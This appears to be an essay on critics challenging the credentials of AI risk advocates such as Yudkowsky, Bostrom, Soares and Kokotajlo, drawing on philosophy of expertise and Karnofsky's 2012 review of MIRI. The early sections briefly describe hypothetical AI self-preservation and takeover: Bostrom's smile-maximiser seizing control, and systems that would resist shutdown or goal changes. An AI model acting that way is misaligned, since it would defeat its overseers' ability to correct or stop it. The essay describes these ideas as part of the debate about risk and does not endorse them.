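# Challenges to the credentials of self-taught and philosophy-trained AI risk advocates

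## Who the challenged advocates are and which credentials they lack

Since around 2000, a small group of writers and researchers has warned that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone. Some of the best known have no university degree, trained in philosophy rather than computer science, or have published little in journals. Critics often point this out. A credential challenge is an argument for discounting or ignoring a claim because its author lacks a degree, a publication record or practical experience in the subject. The usual reply is that whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on who makes it.

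Critics have most often challenged the credentials of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom, Nate Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo. Only Yudkowsky is self-taught. Bostrom and Kokotajlo trained as philosophers, and Soares is a former software engineer with a degree in computer science.

### What they warn of

The advocates' warning begins with machine learning, the branch of AI behind today's leading systems, in which systems learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Engineers choose the data, the training procedure and a measure of success, but they do not write the resulting behaviour line by line and may not be able to predict it. The advocates think that machine learning, or whatever comes after it, may produce superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect much better than the best human minds in practically every field.

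They then argue that such a system may pursue goals its makers did not intend. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make people smile. While it is weak, it does useful or amusing things and people smile. Once it is far more capable, it takes control and fixes electrodes to everyone's facial muscles, because that is a surer way to produce smiles. This can happen without malice if the AI's goal matches what people want while it is weak but no longer does once it is strong.

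Another idea, instrumental convergence, explains why a wide range of goals might lead to trouble. Some means help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would seek them. A system for proving theorems and a system for running a factory would both do better if they had more computers and money, and if nobody switched them off or rewrote their goals. Bostrom set this out in "The Superintelligent Will", a 2012 paper in *Minds and Machines*. If he is right, a superintelligence could come into conflict with people without being hostile to them, and the advocates expect that people would lose. That outcome is the central case of an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects.

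The four differ in how alarmed they are. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would very probably cause human extinction. Bostrom takes the danger seriously but also thinks every plausible path to a really great future includes machine superintelligence at some point.

### Four careers

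Yudkowsky, born in Chicago in 1979, left middle school because of chronic illness and attended neither high school nor college. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and he is still a research fellow there. On his website he divides his work between human rationality and artificial intelligence. Much of it first appeared on blogs, including LessWrong, the discussion site he founded in 2009.

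Yudkowsky's academic publications are mostly book chapters and workshop papers. Two of the chapters appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), which Bostrom co-edited, and Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* lists another that the two men wrote together for *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). A critic could fairly object that Bostrom is an ally, so his support is not independent endorsement. That objection applies less to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, two computer scientists who discuss one of the 2008 chapters in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Matuschak mentions in *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a short page of notes, that the young Yudkowsky tried to approach AI through a programming language, Flare. He has since worked in theory and public argument.

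The post *You appear to be winning this round, so what's the problem?* reproduces an old Wikipedia text that introduced him as a "writer, blogger, and advocate". Journalists and reference works now often call him an AI researcher. He earned no degree in between, and because nobody licenses AI researchers, people can keep disputing either label.

Bostrom, by contrast, lists several degrees: a BA from Gothenburg in philosophy, mathematics, mathematical logic and artificial intelligence, an MA from Stockholm in philosophy and physics, a master's thesis in computational neuroscience at King's College London, and a doctorate in philosophy from the London School of Economics. He lectured at Yale from 2000 to 2002 and then moved to Oxford, where he directed the Future of Humanity Institute from 2005 until it closed in April 2024 and was a professor from 2008. He now leads the Macrostrategy Research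 Initiative, which he founded, and his media page, *Media resources and contact information*, lists his title there as Director of Research. All the positions he lists are at universities or research institutes, and none is a job building AI systems.

Nick Bostrom's credentials are sometimes overstated and sometimes understated. A January 2021 copy of the Wikipedia article *Nick Bostrom* credits him with "B.A. degrees" in four subjects, but he claims a single degree that covered all four. The list behind his own total of 200 publications includes reprints, newspaper articles, a foreword and letters to a journal, and three of the items under "Journal papers" are working papers. It also includes plenty of refereed work, in *Mind*, *Ethics* and *The Journal of Philosophy* among others. Calling him just a philosopher leaves out the physics, computational neuroscience and mathematical logic that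 the University of Oxford's *Professor Nick Bostrom* lists alongside philosophy. However, he studied AI as part of a first degree that ended in 1994, long before the methods behind present systems were developed.

Soares earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and economics from George Washington University in 2011. MIRI's profile *Nate Soares* lists his earlier jobs as engineer at Google and Microsoft, research associate at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and contractor for the US Department of Defense. According to *Nate Soares* on the career site The Org, at Google he worked on Compute Engine, a service for renting computing power, and at Microsoft on the status bar, icons and other visual parts of Office 2013. These details are plausible but unconfirmed. His work at both companies was on commercial software rather than AI. He joined MIRI in 2014 and became its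 executive director in 2015 and its president in 2023. In 2020, he and Benjamin Levinstein published "Cheating Death in Damascus", a paper on decision theory (the study of rational choice), in *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading philosophy journal.

Soares's publication record has also been overstated. When he spoke at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, in 2015, ITIF's speaker page, *Nate Soares*, described "Corrigibility" as a conference paper of the AAAI, the main American association for AI research. Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues had published the paper, which is about AI systems that accept correction from their makers, through a workshop held alongside the conference. Workshops usually select papers less strictly than the conference does, so the error matters to anyone assessing his publications.

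Kokotajlo graduated in philosophy from Notre Dame in 2014 and took a master's degree in philosophy at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill in 2017. He began doctoral study there but lists no doctorate. From 2022 to 2024 he worked in OpenAI's governance division. When he resigned, he refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, which put about $2 million of equity at risk, although he later confirmed that he had kept the equity. His refusal is good evidence that he meant what he said about the company, but not that he has technical skill. He now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, and is known mainly for his forecasts, which he published online rather than in journals.

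### Degree, publications, practice

"Not an expert" can mean that someone has no relevant degree, has no peer-reviewed publications, or has never built an AI system. A degree indicates that a university taught and examined a person, often a long time ago. Peer review indicates that specialists read a particular paper and found it fit to publish, which is a weaker judgment than finding it true. Building AI systems exposes a person to failures and surprises that may not appear in any paper.

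The four advocates differ in whether they have degrees, academic papers and practical experience in AI. Bostrom has the degrees and papers but not the practical experience. Soares has the most relevant degree of the four and years of engineering experience, but his refereed work is in decision theory and his engineering was not in AI. Kokotajlo spent two years at a company that trains leading AI systems, where his job let him observe that work but not do it. Yudkowsky has no degree but has more academic publications than the phrase "self-taught" might suggest.

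People outside this group have also done AI work without formal training in machine learning. Amanda Askell wrote her doctorate on infinite ethics, a branch of moral philosophy, and since 2021 has headed the team at the AI company Anthropic that shapes the character of its Claude models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, has a doctorate in theoretical physics and is known for the scaling laws that relate a language model's performance to its size, data and computing power. Their careers suggest that the lack of a machine learning degree is weak evidence on its own that someone can't do the work. A lack of practical experience looks like a more serious gap.

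*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) collects sceptics' objections to warnings about AI risk. One is that many leading safety researchers do not write code and so cannot judge the risk. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who sides firmly with those who are worried, replies that nobody needs to work in a wet lab to understand the danger of a pandemic from biological weapons.

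The reply is sound but limited. A person can understand that a pathogen might kill millions without having cultured one, but a laboratory worker probably knows more about how hard it would be to make, or how soon someone might manage it. Similarly, an outsider can follow the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, since it is an argument about goals and means, but claims about what training procedures produce, or how quickly systems will improve, depend much more on things that practitioners see every day. The objection also depends on what "coder" means. Soares is plainly a coder if the word means a programmer, but his earlier jobs do not qualify him if it means someone who trains AI models.

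### Discounting, refusing to examine, excluding

Critics also respond to a missing credential in different ways. The mildest response is to give the claim less weight. Yampolskiy, an AI risk advocate, does this to skeptics of AI risk. He complains that public debate includes web developers, psychologists and "professional atheists", and argues that their lack of formal training should significantly discount what they say about AI safety, just as we listen to oncologists about cancer and feel free to ignore lawyers. He applies the rule to AI researchers too, arguing that their expertise doesn't automatically extend to safety, just as an expert on cement isn't necessarily an expert on where to put the emergency exits.

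This is in tension with his reply about the wet lab. If someone who writes no code can see the danger, a web developer with no training in AI safety can presumably find a flaw in the argument that it exists. Yampolskiy could answer that AI safety is the relevant field and its members have the relevant knowledge. But people mostly enter that field because they already think the risk is serious, so favouring its members would mean discounting most of the dissent without examining it. Both camps challenge credentials when it helps their case.

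Refusing to examine a claim goes further. Yampolskiy also records the crudest form of this refusal, which is that the advocates are uneducated and "so they are wrong". This is a mistake, because a person without schooling can be right. A more careful critic would say only that time is short and that unqualified people's claims are rarely worth examining. The article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* on RationalWiki, a site devoted to debunking pseudoscience, comes close to a dismissal. It accurately states that he has "no formal training in the subjects he writes about". But it also puts scare quotes around "research" in a heading on his AI work, and his lack of training alone does not justify that judgement of the work.

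In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* (2016), the science journalist John Horgan noted that Yudkowsky never attended college and found "the arrogance of the autodidact" in his writings, but still interviewed him about his ideas. Horgan also admitted that an earlier conversation, in 2008, had gone badly because he took Yudkowsky for a disciple of the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

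The third use is to deny the author a platform, such as a place at a conference or hearing, or space in a newspaper. The critic then decides on the audience's behalf. This has some justification, since listeners often cannot check a technical claim and may take the invitation itself as a mark of competence. But it is easy to confuse banning a speaker with giving the only free place to someone better qualified. ITIF gave Soares a place in its 2015 debate on whether superintelligent computers threaten humanity. Pressure over who gets heard can also come from the advocates' side. Yampolskiy passes on proposals by Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, for countering misinformation about superintelligence, including imposing "reputation costs" and steering media attention towards constructive debate. Baum's proposals target false content rather than missing degrees, but they could affect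 a speaker in a similar way.

Each of these uses needs its own defence. A missing credential might justify trusting a person's forecast less without justifying a refusal to read their argument, and neither judgement is enough to decide whether a legislature should hear that person. The disputes from 2012 to 2026 therefore raise the questions of which uses of the challenge were justified and how they affected the credibility of AI risk research as a field.

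## When a missing credential counts against a claim

Critics of the AI risk advocates have good reason to care about credentials, because most readers cannot check the argument for themselves. Someone who has never trained a machine learning system can't easily tell whether a claim about what training does is true, well supported or out of date. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks what such a reader can reasonably do. He describes a novice who hears two supposed experts contradict each other, has no opinion of his own that he trusts, and must decide which one to believe before he could become an expert himself.

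### What a lay reader can't check

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if novices can't know whether it is true, and he assumes that such statements make up much of any expert's argument. Even novices who accept the premises may misjudge how strongly they support the conclusion. They also won't know most of the objections specialists would raise, or the answers to them. For readers of popular books about AI, these unknown objections are probably the biggest problem, because an argument looks complete to anyone who doesn't know what it leaves out. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later article, calls the idea that novices could settle such issues for themselves "extremely unpromising".

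A novice can still watch how the speakers perform. If one speaker rebuts all of her opponent's evidence and the opponent never rebuts hers, Goldman takes this as some indication that she knows more. He puts much less trust in speed and smoothness, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. This warning applies particularly to Yudkowsky, who built much of his readership with essays and fiction. The clarity of his posts is better evidence that he writes well than that he understands neural networks.

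Credentials help because they pass on the judgement of people who can check. Goldman treats a degree as a report by established experts that the holder has mastered the methods they consider fundamental and knows what they consider the basic facts. Peer review does something similar for a single paper. Reviewers look for errors that a lay reader would miss, and the critics claim that they stop many of these from reaching print. Goldman notes that in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court recommended four criteria for admitting scientific testimony, one of which is whether the evidence has been peer reviewed and published. None of the four is necessary or sufficient. Much of what Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo have written was released without peer review.

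A missing credential is evidence against someone's ability only to the extent that a competent person would probably have obtained it. Failing an exam is stronger evidence of low ability than never taking it. Yudkowsky left school because of illness, so his lack of a degree is weaker evidence about his ability than critics tend to assume. His shortage of refereed machine learning papers over a long career is harder to explain this way, although it may partly reflect his choice of subject and audience.

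### Why clever outsiders go wrong

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne defines epistemic trespassers as experts in one field who pass judgement on questions in another, where they lack the evidence or skills that its experts have. He opens with the chemist Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and the common cold. Medical researchers tested the treatments and concluded that they had no such effects. Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science.

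Pauling is a good example of what the critics fear. He was brilliant and knew a great deal of chemistry, and most of his audience could not have found his mistake by listening to him. Trespassers often reply that their skills carry over to the new field. Ballantyne thinks they can seldom know this, and cites psychological research on how people transfer learning from one setting to another.

In 1941, researchers repeated a 1908 experiment by having boys at a Cincinnati elementary school fire a BB gun at an underwater target. They first explained refraction to one group, the bending of light that makes a submerged object appear to be somewhere it isn't. When the researchers changed the target's depth, these boys needed fewer shots to hit it than the others did. Their general knowledge helped because the same principle applied to both tasks.

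In a less encouraging study, experimenters slipped an unanswerable question in among ordinary math problems for middle school students. It described a ship carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked for the captain's age. About three in four students answered with a number. One who answered 36 said the problem was easy because he only had to add. His addition was correct, so someone checking only the arithmetic would have found no error.

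Philosophers' reasoning about AI may or may not apply to actual systems. Bostrom's argument about goals and means, for example, applies to machine learning systems only if they have goals in the sense the argument needs. If they don't, a reader could check each step of his reasoning and still miss the problem. Finding out whether they have such goals requires detailed knowledge of the systems.

Ballantyne's paper is less useful to critics who object that an advocate lacks a degree. He takes expertise to consist of evidence and skills, and distinguishes it from the credentials and social markers that let someone speak with authority. By this standard, a self-taught person who had acquired enough of both would be an expert. His argument also does not cover people who have no special expertise in any field, so it fits Bostrom better than Yudkowsky, though the worry about missing evidence and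 skills seems to apply to both. A critic who relies on Ballantyne has to say which evidence or skill the advocate lacks.

Ballantyne thinks outsiders may investigate questions in another field even when they shouldn't hold confident opinions about them, and he suggests that they learn the field or work with people who know it. They can also make conditional claims, of the form "if specialists show that this is true, then that follows". Much of Bostrom's argument has this form, such as his claim that if a system became superintelligent and had a badly chosen goal, it would have reason to resist interference. But the forecast of extinction in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is partly a claim about current techniques, so their lack of experience in training leading systems counts more against it than against the conditional argument.

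Levy and Varley are more forgiving of trespassers. In *Mind the guardrails*, they argue that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But to be justified, they say, an outsider must have a refined sense of how and to whom to defer. By deference they mean taking others' opinions and the shape of existing debates very seriously when making up one's own mind, so an outsider could defer in this sense and still disagree with the specialists.

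### When the argument makes the author irrelevant

Yudkowsky gave his own answer years before most of these disputes, in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, a 2007 essay now on the site Read the Sequences. He imagines a famous geologist, Barry, and a delinquent fourteen-year-old, Charles, who each make a surprising claim about rocks. If neither gives reasons, the listener sensibly believes Barry. If both present equally good technical cases in full, with references that check out, Barry has at best a minor advantage, as long as the listener knows enough to follow both cases.

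"Screens off" in the title is a term from probability theory. One piece of evidence screens off another if someone who already has the first learns nothing more about the claim from the second. In Yudkowsky's example, a sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and the pavement has a 90% chance of being slippery when the sprinkler is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, whether or not they also know that it is night, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

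He thinks authority works through argument in the same way. If a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and experts who come across those arguments tend to believe it. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist, which is valuable to someone who hasn't seen them. To someone who has examined them fully it adds nothing:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

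Given the argument, the expert's belief does not change the probability that the claim is true.

Yudkowsky says the equation holds only if the listener can process the argument, because otherwise technical arguments are "just impressive noises". He also concedes that nobody can get rid of authority completely in practice. A better authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and listeners can't tell what a speaker overlooked from the evidence he did consider. Some steps in an argument rest on intuitions that take decades to acquire. For these reasons, Yudkowsky accepts that when he and E. T. Jaynes, a leading writer on probability theory, make the same statement about that subject, people should give Jaynes slightly more credence. He adds that strong arguments easily outweigh this advantage, and that he once found a small error in one of Jaynes's books.

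The concessions matter more for AI risk than for algebra, because a reader can verify a line of algebra completely, while the advocates' case consists mostly of verbal arguments about systems that don't exist yet. Judging whether present training methods would produce dangerous goals takes something like the experience that Yudkowsky says others can't easily duplicate. So an advocate can't fairly use the principle that argument screens off authority to tell a general audience to ignore credentials. By the same reasoning, a machine learning specialist who has read the argument and can assess it has little excuse for talking about the author's schooling instead.

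### A worked example

Most readers fall somewhere between the specialist and the complete novice, and a simple model gives a feel for how much a credential should matter to them. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that a source's arguments are sound with probability r, and that a reader who meets a flawed argument notices the flaw with probability d. Suppose also that sound arguments never look flawed. An argument can then pass the reader's inspection either because it is sound, which happens with probability r, or because it is flawed and the reader missed the flaw, which happens with probability (1 − r)(1 − d). If the reader finds no flaw, the probability that the argument is sound is

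r / (r + (1 − r)(1 − d))

In a hypothetical case, one source has r = 0.2, another has r = 0.6, and the reader uses the credential to tell them apart.

| Reader's chance of catching a flaw (d) | Source with r = 0.2 | Source with r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (cannot check at all) | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 (weak checker) | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| 0.95 (strong checker) | 0.83 | 0.97 |

A weak checker who finds no flaw should think the argument is probably sound if its author has the credential and probably unsound otherwise. A strong checker who finds no flaw should think it is probably sound either way, and the credential changes the probability by less than 15 percentage points, compared with more than 40 for the weak checker. If either checker finds a flaw, the argument is unsound in this model no matter who wrote it.

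The strong checker still shouldn't ignore the source. Her remaining doubt is about 17% for the less reliable source and 3% for the more reliable one, roughly a fivefold difference. That may matter when the conclusion is that a whole industry should stop. Her check fully screens off the source only when d reaches 1, and few people can check a hard question that well.

More worryingly, readers may misjudge their own d. Someone who believes he would catch 95% of flaws, but catches only 30%, will give an argument from the less reliable source a probability of 0.83 when he should give it 0.26. Fluent writing makes this mistake easier to make because it raises the reader's confidence without improving his ability to check the argument. Clever people reading outside their own subject may be especially prone to this mistake.

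The same formula applies to peer review. If reviewers caught 80% of flawed arguments and let through every sound one, their approval alone would raise the probability that the less reliable source's argument is sound from 0.20 to 0.56, which would remove most of the reason to care that the author has no degree.

People often find imaginary mistakes in arguments they dislike, so the model overrates readers by assuming that sound arguments never look flawed. A reader who rejected sound arguments as often as flawed ones would learn nothing from his own verdict and would be left with r. The model also doesn't specify how to choose r. Critics and advocates would choose very different values for a self-taught writer on AI, and a degree is only one guide to the right value. The accuracy of the writer's earlier predictions is another, and Goldman thinks such track records may be a novice's best evidence.

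### Which experts count

The right value of r also depends on a source's field of expertise, and AI risk doesn't belong to a single field. Ballantyne calls a question hybridized when answering it takes evidence or skills from two or more fields. His example is what caused the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. Whether superintelligence would destroy humanity seems to be a hybridized question too, since it involves machine learning, the theory of rational choice, computer security and the behaviour of companies and governments under competition. If so, machine learning researchers also trespass when they give confident answers to the whole question.

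In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans draw a useful distinction between contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, and interactional expertise, the ability to discuss the field competently with the people who do that work. Collins spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves and learned to talk about their subject without being able to do their research. People acquire interactional expertise through long conversation with practitioners, so reading alone is unlikely to be enough.

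This distinction is more useful than asking whether someone is "an expert". Kokotajlo's two years at OpenAI gave him the chance to acquire interactional expertise in how a leading company builds AI, even though he didn't train the models. Yudkowsky has contributed to the theory of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, but that doesn't give him contributory expertise in building large neural networks. The people who build those networks seem best placed to judge claims about what a particular training method does. It is less obvious that they are best placed to judge what a system far more capable than its makers would do, because nobody has built one.

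Yampolskiy's comparison of AI researchers to cement experts relies on this difference between building a system and judging its safety. The comparison is only partly right. A researcher can spend a career improving a system's performance without studying how it might behave under deliberate attack, or once it can deceive the people testing it. But knowing how networks learn is relevant to whether they will acquire dangerous goals, whereas knowing about cement doesn't help anyone predict where people will run in a fire. Builders therefore have part of the relevant expertise, and safety researchers who don't know how networks learn are missing that part.

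The more serious objection is that Yampolskiy's rule lets the advocates define their own field and then certify one another as its experts. In his Noahpinion post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a reply to Ballantyne, the economist Noah Smith asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. The question is awkward for AI safety because, on Goldman's account, credentials ultimately rest on agreement with the people who award them. If a field's founders treat the belief that extinction is likely as basic knowledge, a credential from them partly shows that the holder agrees.

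In his discussion of head counts, Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's opinion, because they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong. A second person's agreement adds evidence only if that person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. This can happen if she investigated independently, or if she heard the first person's reasons and tested them against objections he hadn't considered. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's general principle about non-independent opinions is not always true, but accepts that relying on head counts is often a bad idea.

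Critics can use Goldman's point against a community that formed around Yudkowsky's writings, where shared conclusions may come from shared reading. But machine learning researchers also learn from the same teachers and textbooks. Many work for companies that profit from AI, and the people who know most about leading AI systems often have a financial interest in whether AI is judged dangerous. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical company sponsors. Safety organisations have a financial interest too, since donors are unlikely to fund work on a danger they don't believe in.

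Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio have since warned that AI could threaten human survival, and LeCun rejects the warning. All three have about the strongest credentials in the field, so ranking speakers by credentials alone doesn't settle the disagreement. Surveys of AI researchers cover more people but raise the same questions about relevance and independence.

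Credentials can still narrow the range of reasonable opinion. When prominent experts take a danger seriously, a critic can no longer say that only amateurs believe in it. LeCun's dissent likewise makes it hard to claim that everyone who understands the technology is afraid of it. To judge who is right, the reader has to look at the reasons they give.

### Hero licences and modesty

Two essays from 2017 take opposite views of what a person without standing should do. Yudkowsky wrote *Hero Licensing* as a supplement to *Inadequate Equilibria*, his book about when individuals can expect to do better than established institutions. In the title, he mocks the idea that people need a licence before they attempt anything important. The essay is an invented conversation, set in 2010, between Yudkowsky and a sceptic called Pat Modesto. They discuss *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, the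 novel-length fan fiction that Yudkowsky had begun to write in the hope of teaching its readers to reason better.

Pat challenges Yudkowsky's credentials by asking whether he has written Harry Potter fan fiction before, and whether he knows the awards, the specialist sites and what readers want. A masked stranger, who is Yudkowsky from 2014, then says the book will become the most reviewed of more than 500,000 Harry Potter stories on one large site and receive at least 15 million page views. The Yudkowsky of 2010 puts the chance of an outcome at least that good at about 10%, while Pat thinks 0.1% would be extremely generous.

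Yudkowsky makes two general complaints about Pat's method. The first is about the "outside view", which means judging a project by how similar projects have turned out. He says a sceptic can always pick a comparison group that predicts failure. For AI risk, a critic might choose self-taught people who announced the end of the world, while an advocate would prefer scientists who gave early warning of a real danger. His second complaint is about Pat's reminder that being wrong feels just like being right. Anyone can say this to anyone, mistaken or not, so it doesn't help tell who is wrong.

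The complaint about reminders is correct, but credentials are still evidence if people who have them are right more often than people who don't. In the worked example, two sources that differ in this way have different values of r. The fan fiction is also a convenient test case for Yudkowsky. If the two estimates had been on record in 2010, the story's success would have favoured his by a hundred to one. But he chose the example himself, and he wrote most of the dialogue in 2014, when he knew how the story had done.

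*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Gregory Lewis, 2017) takes a far stricter view than most people do, arguing that a person should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other equally well-placed person. Suppose Adam thinks a tree is an oak with probability 0.8 and Beatrice thinks 0.4. They know the same facts, have discussed them at length and are equally good judges. An outsider would have no reason to favour either and should say 0.6. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should do the same, because an opinion isn't more reliable for being your own. If Adam shifted the average back towards his own view, he would count his evidence twice, since his 0.8 already includes it.

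If one party to a disagreement is much better informed, a reasonable answer lies closer to that party's view. Lewis compares a lay person's judgement to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock, and says that anyone who can read the clock gains nothing from the sundial. He advises people to find the plausible experts on a question, believe them if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. By this rule, an amateur who has studied economics carefully for a few months should still not take sides when economists are divided.

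Lewis also anticipates the usual reply, that the experts have biases or a record of mistakes, and asks, "How are you better?" An advocate might show that company scientists have a financial interest in dismissing the danger. That reduces the scientists' advantage, but they still know more about the systems, and the advocate may have biases of his own. Lewis adds that most crackpots have a story about why the mainstream doesn't understand them, so having one does little to distinguish an advocate from a crackpot.

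His method is hard to apply to AI risk, however, because people disagree about who the plausible experts are. It also relies on averaging. In his simplest model, the average of ten people's guesses has about a third of the error of a typical single guess, but only if the guesses scatter independently around the truth. Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that everyone shares, which is the problem Goldman identified with followers and common influences. And if the eminent scientists are the relevant experts, their disagreement means that a modest reader could neither share Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster nor treat the chance of disaster as negligible.

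The two essays conflict less than they seem to, because Yudkowsky is mostly defending the decision to attempt something, while Lewis is discussing how confident to be. Both positions are compatible with Ballantyne's distinction between investigating a question and holding a firm opinion about it. A person without credentials can reasonably write a book that experts expect to fail, and readers' responses will soon show whether it succeeded. But by the time events confirmed a forecast of human extinction, nobody could use the result.

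Lewis proposes that someone who thinks he has seen what the experts missed can test this without waiting, by publishing his evidence and watching whether they change their minds. If they move towards his view, he was right about the strength of the evidence, and if they hardly move, he should lower his estimate of it. The test works only if the experts read what he publishes, so a critic who won't read it because the author has no degree can't count the experts' silence against the author.

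## Outside reviews of Yudkowsky's institute, 2012 to 2017

Donors have a better reason than readers to care who is making an argument. A reader can sometimes check a finished argument and largely ignore its author, but a donor pays for work that doesn't exist yet and has to judge whether the people asking for money can do it. Holden Karnofsky had to make this judgment about MIRI several times between 2010 and 2017, first at GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and later at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell.

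When MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, Karnofsky wrote in a post for GiveWell (2010) that he did not consider it a strong opportunity for donors. He added that he was open to changing his mind and would attend its conference, the Singularity Summit. By 2012 he had read most of what the institute had published and was more critical.

### Karnofsky's objections to the argument

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell still didn't plan to recommend the institute. He showed a draft to Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, then posted the critique on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would see it.

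Karnofsky had long kept out of the technical debate because he thought other people were better qualified. Some of the institute's supporters agreed, and dismissed his objections as a layman's misunderstandings. After long discussions with supporters, and with non-supporters who he believed understood the issues well, he changed his mind and publicly questioned the institute's competence.

The institute hoped to develop a theory of "Friendly" AI, meaning a superintelligence whose goals reasonably match what people want. Karnofsky's first objection was that such a system would be extremely dangerous even if its makers were very careful. He put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 90% even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked a formal argument for its safety. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this one would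 allow no experiments before the system was switched on. He quoted a LessWrong commenter, Wei Dai, who pointed out that cryptographers often prove a scheme secure and later find that the proof, or their definition of security, was wrong. This objection does not depend on credentials, since it assumes that the best-qualified people have checked the argument.

His second objection was that the institute had neglected the difference between tools and agents. Both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data, but a tool displays the result and an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave out the instruction to act, and Karnofsky thought nearly all existing software allowed this.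 A superintelligent tool might help people test ideas about safe goals before anyone built an agent. He complained that the institute had published almost nothing on why advanced AI would have to be an agent, and that it was therefore encouraging people to build the more dangerous kind.

Karnofsky also thought the institute's scenario was too specific. He argued that specialised AI systems might change the world so much that any earlier theory of Friendliness became useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He thought there was an over 90% chance that its distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

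He concluded that the institute's work would most likely not affect the risk of extinction, and that if it did, it would increase the risk. His two figures of 90% are intuitions, and he admitted that he had no tight argument for the first. But his objections were to the institute's reasoning, so a reader could assess them without knowing anything about its staff.

### His objections to the organisation

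Karnofsky then turned to the institute's staff, warning that this part might seem personal or mean-spirited. He said he couldn't avoid it because the institute was not repeating activities that had worked before, so donors had to rely on the staff's general competence.

Karnofsky thought that if the institute had argued such important claims well, they should have attracted more impressive endorsements. Supporters had pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, but he could find no statement in which either agreed with the institute's specific views, and their talks suggested that they disagreed. He had heard of at least one relevant endorsement, from Moshe Looks. In a 2011 conversation with Karnofsky, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a supporter of the institute, described Looks as the lead developer of general AI at Google. According to Tallinn, Looks had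 told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky, even if it was annoying to admit that he was right (Tallinn and Karnofsky 2011). This endorsement came from someone in the field, but it was second-hand and didn't specify what Yudkowsky was right about.

Karnofsky also objected that the institute avoided tests of its own ability. He suggested that it develop harmless but useful inventions, preferably ones people would pay for, to find out whether its ideas worked. This mattered more because its staff and supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational. Their main evidence was the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on how to think. Karnofsky had read most of them, enjoyed them and disagreed with little, but he didn't think they showed that their author was rational, any more than good essays about basketball would show that the writer could play.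 He feared that the institute's belief in its own rationality led it to blame critics for reasoning poorly when it should have improved its arguments.

He also complained that the institute published little for the size of its staff, who seemed to spend more time on blog posts and rationality training than on AI. The institute had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, about 22% of that year's budget, and he found its public explanation unsatisfactory.

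Karnofsky challenged the institute's credentials by citing its thin record of publications and practical achievements, but he never mentioned degrees. He came closest when he wrote that he saw "no qualifications or achievements" to suggest that the staff were well suited to understanding the main issues in AI or coordinating the construction of a Friendly AI. As evidence of superior rationality, he would have accepted successful businesses, prestigious awards, clear innovations, or wealth and power, any of which Yudkowsky could have supplied without having gone to school.

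Karnofsky also judged the institute's people by their arguments. The first organisational fault he listed was that the institute's arguments were weak, even though raising awareness of AI risk was one of its main goals. His approach is easier to defend than that of critics who dismiss an argument because its author has no degree, since he had examined the arguments first.

Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he met relied mainly on the claim that the institute's goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity. If this were right, donors would have no reason to check anyone's record. Karnofsky rejected the claim, and noted in 2012 that Yudkowsky and other prominent figures at the institute did too.

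### What the institute conceded and changed

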